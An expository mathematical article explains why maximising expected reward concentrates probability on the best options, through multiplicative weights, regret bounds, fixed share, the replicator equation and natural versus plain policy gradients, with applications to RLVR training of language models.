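# Why maximising a scalar reward concentrates probability: multiplicative weights, replicator dynamics and entropy loss

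## Probability, reward and three claims about concentration

In many models of learning and evolution, a probability distribution over a set of options changes step by step, and options with higher reward gain probability at the expense of the rest. Such update rules appear in online learning (the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions), in evolutionary biology, where the options are types in a population, and in game theory, where they are strategies. Developers of language models use related rules to train models on scored answers. After many updates, a few options often hold nearly all the probability. How concentrated the distribution becomes depends on mathematical conditions that short statements of the result often leave out.

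### Options, shares and mean reward

An option is anything a distribution can put probability on, such as an action, a strategy, a type of organism or an answer to a question. The probability p_i of option i is its share. Shares are never negative and add up to 1. The full list of shares is the policy, and learning means changing it. Each option also has a reward r_i, a number that measures how good it is.

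Four options, A to D, will serve as the example throughout.

| Option | Starting share | Reward | Reward gap | Share × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to the mean reward, V = 0.44, which is the average reward from drawing options at random according to the policy. An option's reward gap is the best available reward minus its own. A and B have a gap of zero and together form the best set. The worst option starts with the largest share, and the two best options start with the smallest shares.

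A policy is also a point in a geometric figure called a simplex. With two options the simplex is a line segment, with three a triangle and with four a tetrahedron. At each corner, one option has probability 1. The edge between corners A and B contains every policy that uses only options A and B. Corners, edges and sides are all called faces. The same picture applies to language models if each complete chain of reasoning is treated as one option, as in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026). With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of chains is vast but finite, so the model's policy for a given question is a point in a simplex with one corner per chain.

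The Shannon entropy of a policy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out it is. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero at a corner and largest, at log n, when all n options are equally likely. The starting policy has an entropy of 1.142 nats, against a maximum of log 4 = 1.386, so it is about as spread out as 3.1 equally likely options.

The KL divergence of a policy p from another policy q is Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), and it is zero only when the two are equal. The order matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The starting policy diverges from the uniform one by 0.244 nats, while the uniform policy diverges from the starting one by 0.311. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score the steps of another model's reasoning, relates KL divergence to entropy: −KL(p, q) = H(p) + Σ p_i log q_i. A policy with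 low divergence from q therefore combines high entropy with more probability on the options that are already likely under q.

### Why the average is highest at a corner

Moving 0.01 of probability from D to A raises mean reward by 0.01, and the gain would be the same if A already held 0.90. Moving probability from A to B never changes mean reward. Mean reward is linear in the shares, meaning that the effect of a given move doesn't depend on the current shares.

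A short calculation gives the maximum. Write r* for the best reward. Because the shares add up to 1,

r* − V = Σ p_i (r* − r_i).

The shortfall from the best reward is thus the average reward gap. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.56, which equals 1 − 0.44. No term in the sum can be negative, so V cannot exceed r*, and it equals r* only when every option with a positive gap has a share of zero. If one option is strictly best, the only maximum is its corner. If several tie for best, every point on the face they span is a maximum. If A and B tied for best in the example, that face would be the whole edge between them.

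Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described mixed strategies as points in a simplex and showed that, because payoffs are linear, a player can do no better by mixing than by choosing the best single strategy. He concluded that an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to optimal options, though it may mix several of them.

*Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), illustrates the difference with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show a coin and the first wins a dollar if the coins match. If the second player shows heads with probability 0.5, the first player wins half the time whatever their own probability p of showing heads, so every p is optimal. Any other probability for the second player breaks the tie. At 0.4, for example, the first player's chance of winning is 0.6 − 0.2p, so the only best choice is to show tails for certain.

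Ties are the normal case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on answers that a program can check. The checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other, so all correct answers tie. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that the objective therefore has the same value for a policy that always gives the same correct answer, one that spreads probability evenly over all correct answers, and any mixture in between.

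The same geometry holds for decisions made over several steps. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses expected return as the inner product of a reward vector and the distribution over the states that a policy visits. At least one of the policies that maximise a given reward lies at a corner, though others may not.

### Concentration, entropy loss and fixation

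Discussions of reward maximisation often fail to distinguish three claims. Concentration means the options outside the best set lose all their probability in the long run. Entropy loss means the policy ends less spread out than it began. Fixation means a single option takes all the probability, whether or not it is the best. The table compares the starting policy with some possible end points.

| Policy (shares of A, B, C, D) | Mean reward | Entropy | KL from the start |
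|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.142 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.562 | 1.609 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 1.753 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.897 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.204 |

The policy with shares 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B has the maximum mean reward and puts no probability on C or D, but it keeps two options, so concentration does not imply fixation. The converse also fails, since the policy in the last row always chooses C and has zero entropy but earns less than the maximum reward.

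Entropy loss is a separate claim, because concentration lowers entropy only when the starting policy is more spread out than the final distribution over the best options. In the example, entropy does fall, because two surviving options can have an entropy of at most log 2 = 0.693, which is below the starting value. But if D starts with probability 0.99 and A and B with 0.005 each, and A and B end with equal shares, entropy rises from 0.063 to 0.693.

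Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) keep the claims separate in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They write that if one sequence of words has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that sequence, and if several tie, it puts probability only on those. Other papers omit the second case. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state as a proposition that any optimal policy for expected accuracy puts probability 1 on a single correct answer. Their appendix contradicts this by showing that every distribution over the correct answers reaches the same maximum. It arrives at a single answer only by limiting the analysis to corner optima, where one answer has all the probability.

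Their measurements still hold. Training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with the RLVR algorithm GRPO raised its average confidence in its answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Probability did concentrate, but the proposition can't explain why it would concentrate on one correct answer instead of several.

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) contains a milder mistake. Its lemma proves that some deterministic policy is optimal, which doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that training without regularisation "inevitably leads to deterministic policies". The conclusion does hold for the optimum if no two options have exactly the same reward, and ties are rare in that paper because its rewards are log-probabilities. The inference fails where rewards are 0 or 1, since several options can then tie for the highest reward.

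Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and call collapse onto one outcome inevitable even when rewards are equal. The objective alone doesn't imply this, because every mix of the tied outcomes A and B has the same expected reward. Their argument relies on the path a particular update rule takes. Whether one tied outcome takes over depends on that rule and on sampling noise.

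Whether probability has concentrated also depends on what counts as one option. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two end points of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Under their proposed correction, the policy kept comparable probability on both end points but lost most of its variety among paths, settling on a few to each.

### What the usual argument assumes

The corner argument says where the maximum lies. To conclude that a learning process will get there, one needs more:

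1. **Each option has one fixed reward.** In a game the reward of an option depends on what the other players do, so the best corner can move as they learn.
2. **The objective is the plain average.** Each reward counts in proportion to the option's share, and nothing else counts.
3. **Updates are exact.** They use the true shares and rewards instead of a sample. In a batch of 8 random draws from the starting policy, A fails to appear about two times in three.
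4. **Nothing pulls the policy back.** Entropy bonuses, penalties for departing from a reference policy, and mutation all do. With a KL penalty towards a reference that includes every option, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves, the optimum is unique and gives every option some probability.
5. **Training goes on long enough.** The worse options shrink exponentially relative to the best, but under exact updates of this kind no share reaches zero in finite time. C, with its gap of 0.2, lasts much longer than D.

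The plain average is contested as an account of what people want, although it looks like the least controversial item on the list. Osborne describes a choice between 2 million dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 10 million with probability 0.10, 2 million with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain sum. When the choice is between 2 million with probability 0.11 and 10 million with probability 0.10, many take the latter. No assignment of values to the three amounts makes both choices maximise an average, because the second pair is the first with a 0.89 chance of 2 million, shared by both options, replaced by a 0.89 chance of nothing. Osborne notes that the stakes were hypothetical and calls the evidence suggestive.

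Ordinary caution, by contrast, preserves linearity. If the best, middle and worst of three outcomes have values 10, 9 and 0, a person who maximises the average value will prefer the middle outcome for certain to any gamble between the best and worst that offers the best with probability below 0.9. This caution comes from the values assigned to the outcomes, so the average is still linear in the probabilities and its maximum is still at a corner.

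Using the plain average as a training objective is a design choice, not a hypothesis about anyone's preferences. Evidence on human choice is relevant to whether the objective is wise, but not to where its maximum lies.

### Whether "scalar" does the work

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar attribute the loss of diversity in language models to "scalar" objectives, meaning those that reduce everything to a single number. But the full objective they recommend is also scalar. It combines expected reward with an entropy term, a penalty on similar answers and a KL penalty, and it has a unique maximum at which every option keeps some probability. Their framework therefore suggests that diversity is lost because of how plain expected reward depends on the options' probabilities.

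Splitting the reward into several parts does not help either, if fixed weights then combine them. Suppose that correctness gives A, B, C and D the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, while brevity gives them 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. With weights of one half each, the combined scores are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, which are exactly the rewards of the example. In general, for rewards numbered k with fixed weights w_k,

Σ_k w_k (Σ_i p_i r_ik) = Σ_i p_i (Σ_k w_k r_ik).

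A weighted sum of several average rewards is the average of one combined reward. Changing the weights may move the maximum to another corner or face, but the objective remains linear, so no fixed weights can make a mixture strictly better than every option in it.

A nonlinear combination of average scores can require a policy to keep more than one option. Suppose one option scores 1 on correctness and 0 on brevity, and another scores the reverse. If the objective is a weighted sum with 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity, the best policy always picks the correct option. With equal weights, every policy scores 0.5. If the objective is instead the smaller of the two average scores, either option alone scores 0, while an even mixture scores 0.5 and no other policy does as well. This objective also returns a single number, but it is not linear in the options' probabilities.

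## Multiplicative weights: why worse options decay exponentially

When rewards are fixed, an update rule called multiplicative weights leads to the highest mean reward, and one formula describes its whole path. Computer scientists developed the rule for prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster hears several experts, makes a prediction, learns the right answer and then decides how much to trust each expert next time.

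### From expert advice to an update rule

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) gave every expert an initial weight of one and took a weighted vote on each yes-or-no question. When the vote was wrong, they multiplied the weight of each expert who had been wrong by a fixed number below 1. A positive number lets those experts keep some influence, whereas zero removes them permanently and may eventually leave no experts.

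Suppose the number is one half. Whenever the vote is wrong, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. An expert who makes m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. With n experts, the number of mistakes M made by the vote therefore satisfies n(3/4)^M ≥ (1/2)^m, which gives

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

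If the best of 16 experts makes 10 mistakes, the vote makes at most 33. This bound holds for any sequence of questions, and it depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method to losses of any size between 0 and 1. They describe a gambler who divides a fixed stake among his friends before each horse race, according to how well each friend has done so far. Their algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each weight by β^loss, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey of the idea's many rediscoveries in game theory, optimisation and machine learning, point out that a change of sign turns losses into gains. With rewards, and with β written as exp(−η), the rule is

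p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) exp(η r_i) / Σ_j p_j(t) exp(η r_j).

Here t counts steps and η is the learning rate. The denominator only makes the shares add up to 1. In the four-option example, one step at η = 0.1 multiplies the weights of A and B by 1.105, C's by 1.083 and D's by 1. The weights then add up to 1.046, and dividing by this total lowers D's share from 0.500 to 0.478, although D's weight has not changed.

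### The exponential tilt and the ratio law

Two steps multiply each starting share by exp(η r_i) twice, and the two denominators merge into one. After t steps, with accumulated learning τ = ηt,

p_i(τ) = p_i(0) exp(τ r_i) / Σ_j p_j(0) exp(τ r_j).

This is the exponential tilt of the starting policy. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 lead to the same policy as ten steps at 0.1. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy, because the constant cancels. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

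Dividing the formula for option i by the formula for any member of the best set removes the denominator:

p_i(τ) / p_best(τ) = [p_i(0) / p_best(0)] × exp(−τ × gap_i).

Under this ratio law, a worse option's probability decays exponentially relative to a better one's. Each unit of τ divides D's ratio to A by 2.72 and C's ratio to A by 1.22. B has the same reward as A, so it stays exactly three times as likely. Multiplicative weights preserves the starting proportions of tied options, which is why the example ends with A at 0.25 and B at 0.75 rather than with all the probability on one option.

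| τ | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.238 | 0.390 | 0.292 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.478 | 0.352 | 0.011 | 0.919 |
| 20 | 0.243 | 0.730 | 0.027 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.995 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C gains probability at first even though it is not among the best options. The ratio of its probability to A's falls from the start, but its share grows as long as its reward is above the mean. Differentiating the tilt shows that a share changes at the rate p_i(r_i − V) per unit of τ, where V is the mean reward. This is the replicator equation of the next section. At the start, D holds half the probability and keeps the mean reward down at 0.44, well below C's reward of 0.8. C's share peaks at 0.431 when the mean reward reaches 0.8, at τ = ln 10, or about 2.3, and then C loses probability to A and B.

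D is the most likely option until τ = 0.64, then C until τ = 3.47, and B from then on. If training stopped at τ = 2, the inferior option C would still be the most likely, even though every update had been correct.

The formula also requires every option to start with some probability, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. Avramopoulos (2014), in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, proves that Hedge leaves the probabilities unchanged whenever all the options with nonzero probability have equal cost. A policy that starts entirely on C therefore stays there. If all four options start with some probability, the rule ends with all of it split between A and B.

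### How long concentration takes

Let P be the combined starting share of the best set, Δ the smallest positive reward gap and ε the share below which the worse options should fall. By the ratio law, the combined share of the worse options, divided by that of the best set, is at most (1 − P)/P × exp(−τΔ). The worse options together therefore hold no more than ε once

τ ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln((1 − P)/P) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)].

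With P = 0.2, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this gives τ = 29.9. The true figure is about 25, because the bound treats D as if it were as good as C. D's share falls to 1% at τ = 5.1 and soon becomes negligible. The ratio of C's probability to that of the best set is 1.5 × exp(−0.2τ), which falls to 1/99 at τ = 25.0, when C's share is 1%. At a learning rate of 0.1, D takes about 51 steps to fall to 1% and C takes about 250.

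C's decay is only modestly slower when the best options start out rare. If A and B together had started at 0.0002 instead of 0.20, with C still at 0.30, C would need τ of about 60 to fall to 1%. That is only 2.4 times as long, even though the best options start a thousand times rarer. A smaller reward gap slows the decay much more. With the original starting probabilities and a reward of 0.98 for C, the gap would be a tenth as large and C would need τ of about 250.

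This holds only for exact updates, since an algorithm that learns from samples has to draw a rare option before it can reinforce it.

The main version of the rule in Arora and colleagues' survey multiplies weights by 1 + η r_i instead of exp(η r_i). Ratios still shrink by a constant factor at every step, so the decay is exponential, though slightly slower. At η = 0.1, C takes 273 steps to reach 1% instead of 250.

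### A trade-off between reward and spread

Multiplicative weights also solves an optimisation problem. Write R_i for the total reward of option i so far, which is t × r_i when rewards are fixed. Among all policies q, the tilted policy maximises

Σ q_i R_i − (1/η) KL(q, p(0)),

the total reward q would have earned minus a penalty for distance from the starting policy.

To see why, take the logarithm of the tilt. It gives ln p_i(τ) = ln p_i(0) + η R_i − ln Z, where Z is the denominator. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

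Σ q_i R_i − (1/η) KL(q, p(0)) = (1/η) [ln Z − KL(q, p(τ))].

Only the last term on the right depends on q. It reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals p(τ), so the maximum is unique. If the starting policy is uniform, KL(q, p(0)) equals log n − H(q), so the objective becomes total reward plus 1/η times the entropy, apart from a constant.

Specialists call this view mirror descent with an entropic regulariser. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) uses it to analyse several related algorithms at once.

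The rule contains a term that favours spread, and yet the policy concentrates. Under fixed rewards the total reward grows with every step while the weight on the penalty stays at 1/η. Dividing the objective by t makes the balance visible:

V(q) − (1/τ) KL(q, p(0)).

The penalty's weight relative to mean reward is 1 at τ = 1 and 0.05 at τ = 20. The limit policy has a KL divergence of 1.609 from the starting policy, so at τ = 1 it scores 1 − 1.609 = −0.609, far below the starting policy's 0.44, which carries no penalty. At τ = 20 the limit policy scores 0.920, close to the best possible score of 0.921. An entropy bonus or penalty whose weight does not shrink as τ grows leads to a different end point.

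### The comparison with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the new data, and then renormalises. Multiplicative weights does the same with exp(η r_i) in place of the likelihood. Freund and Schapire call the initial weights a "prior". The two rules are the same when the reward is the log-likelihood and η = 1. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* defines losses as negative log-likelihoods, and Littlestone and Warmuth note that Bayes-optimal classification is a special case of their algorithm.

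A Bayesian multiplies by a new likelihood when new data arrive, whereas multiplicative weights with fixed rewards multiplies each option's weight by the same factor at every step. At η = 1, reaching τ = 25 has the same effect as 25 independent observations, each favouring A over C by a factor of 1.22. But if the exact rewards of A and C are already available, the steps after the first add no information, and the distribution still keeps concentrating.

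Arora and colleagues say the uniform start expresses ignorance and the later fall in entropy shows increased knowledge. That interpretation suits their setting, where new costs arrive each round, but it is misleading when rewards are fixed. B's share of 0.73 at τ = 20 reflects the number of steps and B's head start over A, and is not evidence that B is better than A.

### Learning rates that run out

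Concentration requires τ to grow without limit. If the learning rate shrinks over time, τ is the sum of the learning rates, and that sum may be finite. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, τ never exceeds 1. The policy then only approaches the second row of the table, where C is the most likely option and D has probability 0.292, however long training continues.

τ can grow without limit but very slowly. With a learning rate of 1/t at step t, it grows like the logarithm of t. C's ratio to the best options then shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.2), a power law in the number of steps, and C takes about 40 billion steps to fall to 1%. With a rate of 1/√t, it takes about 175 steps.

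### Rewards that change

The same exponential tilt applies when rewards change from round to round, with total reward in place of τ r_i. Freund and Schapire's formula for the weights contains only each option's starting weight and cumulative loss, so the order of good and bad rounds doesn't affect the final policy. An option's probability approaches zero only if its total reward falls behind another option's without bound.

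Sometimes no option gains a lasting lead. Suppose two options start with a share of 0.5 each, and the first earns 1 in odd rounds while the second earns 1 in even rounds. Their totals never differ by more than 1. At a learning rate of 0.02, the first option's share alternates between 0.500 and 0.505 forever.

Rewards can also change because the shares change. Avramopoulos considers traffic divided between two parallel roads, where the cost of the first road equals its share of the traffic and the cost of the second is ten times its share. The costs are equal when 10/11 of the traffic takes the first road, and no driver then gains by switching. With a small enough learning rate, the traffic settles at this point. At a learning rate of 5, the updates overshoot, and from some starting points the split repeats every three steps, which implies that the system can also behave chaotically.

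### Regret

Because the best option may change from round to round, researchers usually judge these algorithms by their regret, which is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight minus the algorithm's total expected reward. The best option in hindsight has the highest total reward over all rounds, but it need not have the highest reward in any particular round.

The bound on regret follows from tracking the KL divergence between a fixed comparison policy q and the current policy. For rewards r_i(t) in round t, the update rule gives

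KL(q, p(t+1)) = KL(q, p(t)) − η Σ q_i r_i(t) + ln Σ p_i(t) exp(η r_i(t)).

For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the last term is at most η times the algorithm's mean reward plus η²/8. So in any round in which q earns more than the algorithm does, the algorithm moves closer to q by η times the difference, give or take η²/8. The divergence starts at KL(q, p(0)) and cannot fall below zero, which limits how much the algorithm can lose in total. After T rounds,

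regret against q ≤ KL(q, p(0))/η + ηT/8.

From a uniform start, the first term is ln n / η when q is a single option. A learning rate of √(8 ln n / T) minimises the bound, which is then √(T ln n / 2). With 4 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 83, or less than 0.01 per round. Arora and colleagues give a similar proof with slightly different constants. Freund and Schapire note that, in the general case, no algorithm can improve on this √T growth by more than a constant factor.

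In some settings, total regret stays bounded however long the process runs. With fixed rewards and small steps, it approaches 1.609/η in the four-option example, or about 16 at η = 0.1. The number 1.609 is ln(1/0.20), where 0.20 is the initial probability of the set of best options, and it is also the KL divergence of the limit policy from the starting policy. Bayes' rule has a similar bound. The probability it assigns to the data is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most ln(1/p), where p is that hypothesis's prior probability. With N hypotheses that are equally likely at the start, this limit is ln N, which Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) describe as independent of the number of steps.

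Low regret does not require the shares to settle. In the alternating example, either option alone earns 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The algorithm earns about 4,975, because in every second round it puts slightly more than half its probability on the option that is about to lose. Its regret is 25, or 0.0025 per round, and each option still has about half the probability at the end.

Learners playing against each other provide a less contrived example. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) reports that in continuous time a player's regret never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions. It also proves that in a large class of games the players' policies still return close to their starting point infinitely often. A regret bound is therefore a guarantee about reward and does not imply that a policy concentrates.

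### Fixed share: keeping every option available

Performance can also be poor even when regret is low, since the best single option may do badly when conditions change. Suppose the first of two options earns 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and 0 in each of the next 100, while the second earns 0 and then 1. Either option alone earns 100 out of a possible 200. At a learning rate of 0.5, multiplicative weights reduces the second option's share to about 2 × 10⁻²² by round 100. The two shares take another 100 rounds to become equal, so the algorithm earns only about 1 of the 100 points available in the second half.

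Littlestone and Warmuth already had a variant that never lets a weight fall below a certain floor. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied the problem in more detail in *Tracking the Best Expert*. They divided the rounds into segments and compared the algorithm with a forecaster who uses the best expert in each segment. For n experts, ℓ rounds and k changes of expert, the additional loss is of order k log n + k log(ℓ/k). The algorithm needs only one weight per expert and does not have to detect where the segments begin.

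One of the methods they introduced is the fixed-share rule. It first makes the usual multiplicative update, which gives provisional shares v_i, and then mixes in a small uniform part:

p_i = (1 − α) v_i + α/n.

Every option now keeps a share of at least α/n. In the two-option example with α = 0.01, the second option still has a share of about 0.013 after its 100 bad rounds. It overtakes the first option 8 rounds after the change, and the algorithm earns about 90 of the last 100 points.

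The drawback is that the fixed-share rule permanently limits how far probability can concentrate. If the first option had remained the best forever, the rule would still have kept 1.3% of the probability on the second. In the regret bound proved by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, each change of the best option adds at most ln(n/α)/η to the usual terms, which is 10.6 in the example, and each round without a change adds ln(1/(1 − α))/η, or about 0.02. A smaller α reduces the amount added in stable rounds but increases the amount added by each change. The rule is designed to break the ratio law because, under that law, a share that has decayed exponentially takes as long to rebuild as it took to lose.

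## The replicator equation and policy gradients

The exponential tilt gives the policy at each moment under fixed rewards, and the replicator equation gives how fast that policy changes. The equation applies to reproducing populations as well as to learning algorithms. It is also a useful standard for judging policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes GRPO. One version of policy gradient follows the equation exactly. The plain version follows a different path to the best options and can take a hundred times as long to reach them.

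### From growth rates to shares

Suppose a population contains N_i organisms of type i, and each type grows at a constant rate r_i, meaning births minus deaths per head. The number N_i then changes at the rate r_i N_i. The total N changes at the rate V N, where V is the average growth rate. Applying the quotient rule to p_i = N_i/N gives

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − V).

This is the replicator equation, for which *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) cites Taylor and Jonker (1978). A type gains share only if it grows faster than the average. If the four-option example starts with 1,000 organisms, 500 of them are type D, which has a growth rate of zero. At time 5 there are still 500, but the population has grown to about 46,600, so D's share is 1.1%. Type C keeps growing in number even while its share is falling.

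Multiplicative weights leads to the same equation. For a small learning rate η, exp(η r_i) is close to 1 + η r_i and the denominator of the update is close to 1 + ηV, so one step changes p_i by about η p_i (r_i − V). Dividing by η and letting η go to zero gives the replicator equation, with accumulated learning τ as time. When rewards are fixed, the match is exact even for large steps, because the exponential tilt solves the equation. When rewards depend on the shares, large steps can overshoot, as in the traffic example.

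### Two facts about the path

The first fact concerns the speed of improvement. Multiplying the replicator equation by r_i and adding up over all options gives

dV/dt = Σ p_i r_i (r_i − V) = Σ p_i r_i² − V².

The right-hand side is the variance of reward under the current policy. Mean reward therefore never falls, and it rises faster when the rewards of the options in use differ more. In the four-option example, the variance is 0.198 at the start and about 0.001 at τ = 20. The variance is zero when every option in use has the same reward.

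Biologists call this result Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) generalises it to a version in which the quantity that rises is a potential function whose partial derivatives are the rewards. For fixed rewards, this function is the mean reward. The derivation uses no biology, which supports the view in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) that the theorem is a mathematical fact that happens to model evolution.

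Variance also explains why progress can be slow at first. If an option with reward 1 has a share of 0.001 and everything else earns 0, the variance is about 0.001. It rises to 0.25 when the option's share reaches 0.5 and then shrinks again, so mean reward follows an S-shaped curve.

The second fact concerns the distance left to travel. If option b is the only best one, the KL divergence of its corner from the current policy is −ln p_b. Its rate of change is −(dp_b/dt)/p_b, so

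d/dt KL(corner b, p) = −(r* − V).

The divergence falls at a rate equal to the best reward minus the mean reward. Harper does the same calculation for any target distribution q and finds that the divergence falls at a rate equal to q's average reward minus V. In the example, where two options tie, the limit policy can serve as q. Its divergence from the current policy starts at 1.609 and initially falls at a rate of 0.56.

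Together these facts prove convergence without solving the equation. The total shortfall in reward over time is the regret, which the divergence limits to ln(1/P), where P is the starting share of the best set. Since mean reward never falls, the shortfall at time τ is no larger than its average up to that time. Hence

r* − V(τ) ≤ ln(1/P)/τ.

At τ = 20 the bound is 0.080, while the true shortfall is 0.005. The bound is loose here, but it does not depend on the reward gap, so it remains useful when the second-best option is almost as good as the best.

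### How the choice of distance changes the path

Gradient ascent takes the direction that raises the objective most for a step of given length, so its path depends on how we measure length. The ordinary squared length of a change in policy is the sum of the squared changes in the shares. With that measure, and with all four options in use, each share changes at a rate equal to its option's reward minus the unweighted average reward, 0.7. A and B each gain 0.3 per unit of time, C gains 0.1 and D loses 0.7, whatever their current shares. D would reach zero at time 0.71, after which C would start to shrink, reaching zero at time 3.5.

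The Shahshahani metric, named after a mathematical biologist, divides each squared change by the current share:

squared length = Σ (change in p_i)² / p_i.

Under this metric, adding 0.001 to a share of 0.01 counts as a move about seven times as long as adding it to a share of 0.50. Reducing a share to zero takes infinitely many equal proportional cuts. The steepest direction for mean reward is p_i(r_i − V), which is the replicator equation. The division by p_i in the metric makes small shares move less, and because all changes must sum to zero, each reward is compared with V instead of the unweighted average.

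Harper shows that this metric is also the Fisher information metric from statistics, which measures how easily two nearby distributions can be told apart from a sample. For a small change in policy, the squared length is twice the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The population biologist's metric and the KL penalty in multiplicative weights therefore describe the same geometry.

### Natural and plain policy gradients

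Many learning programs don't store the shares directly. They store a number θ_i for each option, called a logit, and calculate the shares with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

A policy gradient method changes the logits so as to raise mean reward. Raising θ_i increases option i's share and reduces all the others in proportion, and the effect on mean reward is

∂V/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − V).

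The plain softmax gradient moves each logit at the rate p_i(r_i − V), where p_i is the option's probability and r_i − V is its advantage. The right-hand side of the replicator equation has the same form, but there it gives the rate of change of the option's share, not its logit.

The natural gradient uses the Fisher metric to measure the length of a step by how much the policy changes. It multiplies the plain gradient by a generalised inverse of F = diag(p) − pp^T, where diag(p) is the matrix with the shares on its diagonal. The plain gradient is F times the vector of rewards, so each logit rises at the rate r_i, apart from a constant common to all logits, which doesn't affect the shares. After time τ, option i's logit has gained τ r_i, up to that constant, and the policy is the exponential tilt.

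*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that natural gradient updates to a softmax policy are identical to multiplicative weights updates. This also holds for decisions made over several steps, where the algorithm applies the update in every state, with the current policy's advantages in place of fixed rewards. In this setting, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the shortfall from the optimal value shrinks exponentially at any constant learning rate.

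The plain gradient has an extra factor p_i. Converting its logit speeds into share speeds gives

dp_i/dt = p_i [p_i (r_i − V) − Σ_j p_j² (r_j − V)].

| Option | Advantage at the start | Share speed, natural gradient | Share speed, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.051 |
| D | −0.44 | −0.220 | −0.078 |

The natural gradient raises the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion and that of C by less. The plain gradient raises C by the largest proportion, 17% per unit of time against 15% for B and 9% for A, because C starts with a larger share. C therefore gains on A and B despite its lower reward, which the ratio law rules out under multiplicative weights. The next table shows both methods over a longer period. Time is the learning rate times the number of steps, and the steps are small enough to treat the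 path as continuous.

| Event | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| C's share peaks | 0.43 at time 2.3 | 0.52 at time 8.5 |
| B overtakes C | 3.5 | about 17 |
| D falls to 1% | 5.1 | about 55 |
| C falls to 1% | 25 | about 220 |

Both methods eliminate C and D. Under the plain gradient, B also ends up much more probable than A, because the factor p_i amplifies initial differences in probability between equally good options.

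### Plateaus and slow tails

The case of two options shows where the extra time goes. Let x be the share of the better option and Δ the reward gap. Its advantage is (1 − x)Δ and the other option's is −xΔ. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = Δ x (1 − x).

Under the plain gradient, one logit rises at the rate Δx(1 − x) and the other falls at the same rate. The difference between them grows twice as fast, and a change in that difference changes x by a further factor of x(1 − x). Therefore

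dx/dt = 2Δ x² (1 − x)².

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same expression for the probability that a learner cooperates in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper replaces Δ with the difference in total reward between cooperating and defecting, which can be negative.

Near the end of training, the worse option's share y = 1 − x is small. The replicator equation then gives dy/dt ≈ −Δy, so y decays exponentially. The plain gradient gives dy/dt ≈ −2Δy², so y ≈ 1/(2Δt). This decay is slower because the updates to the worse option's logit shrink as the option becomes rare.

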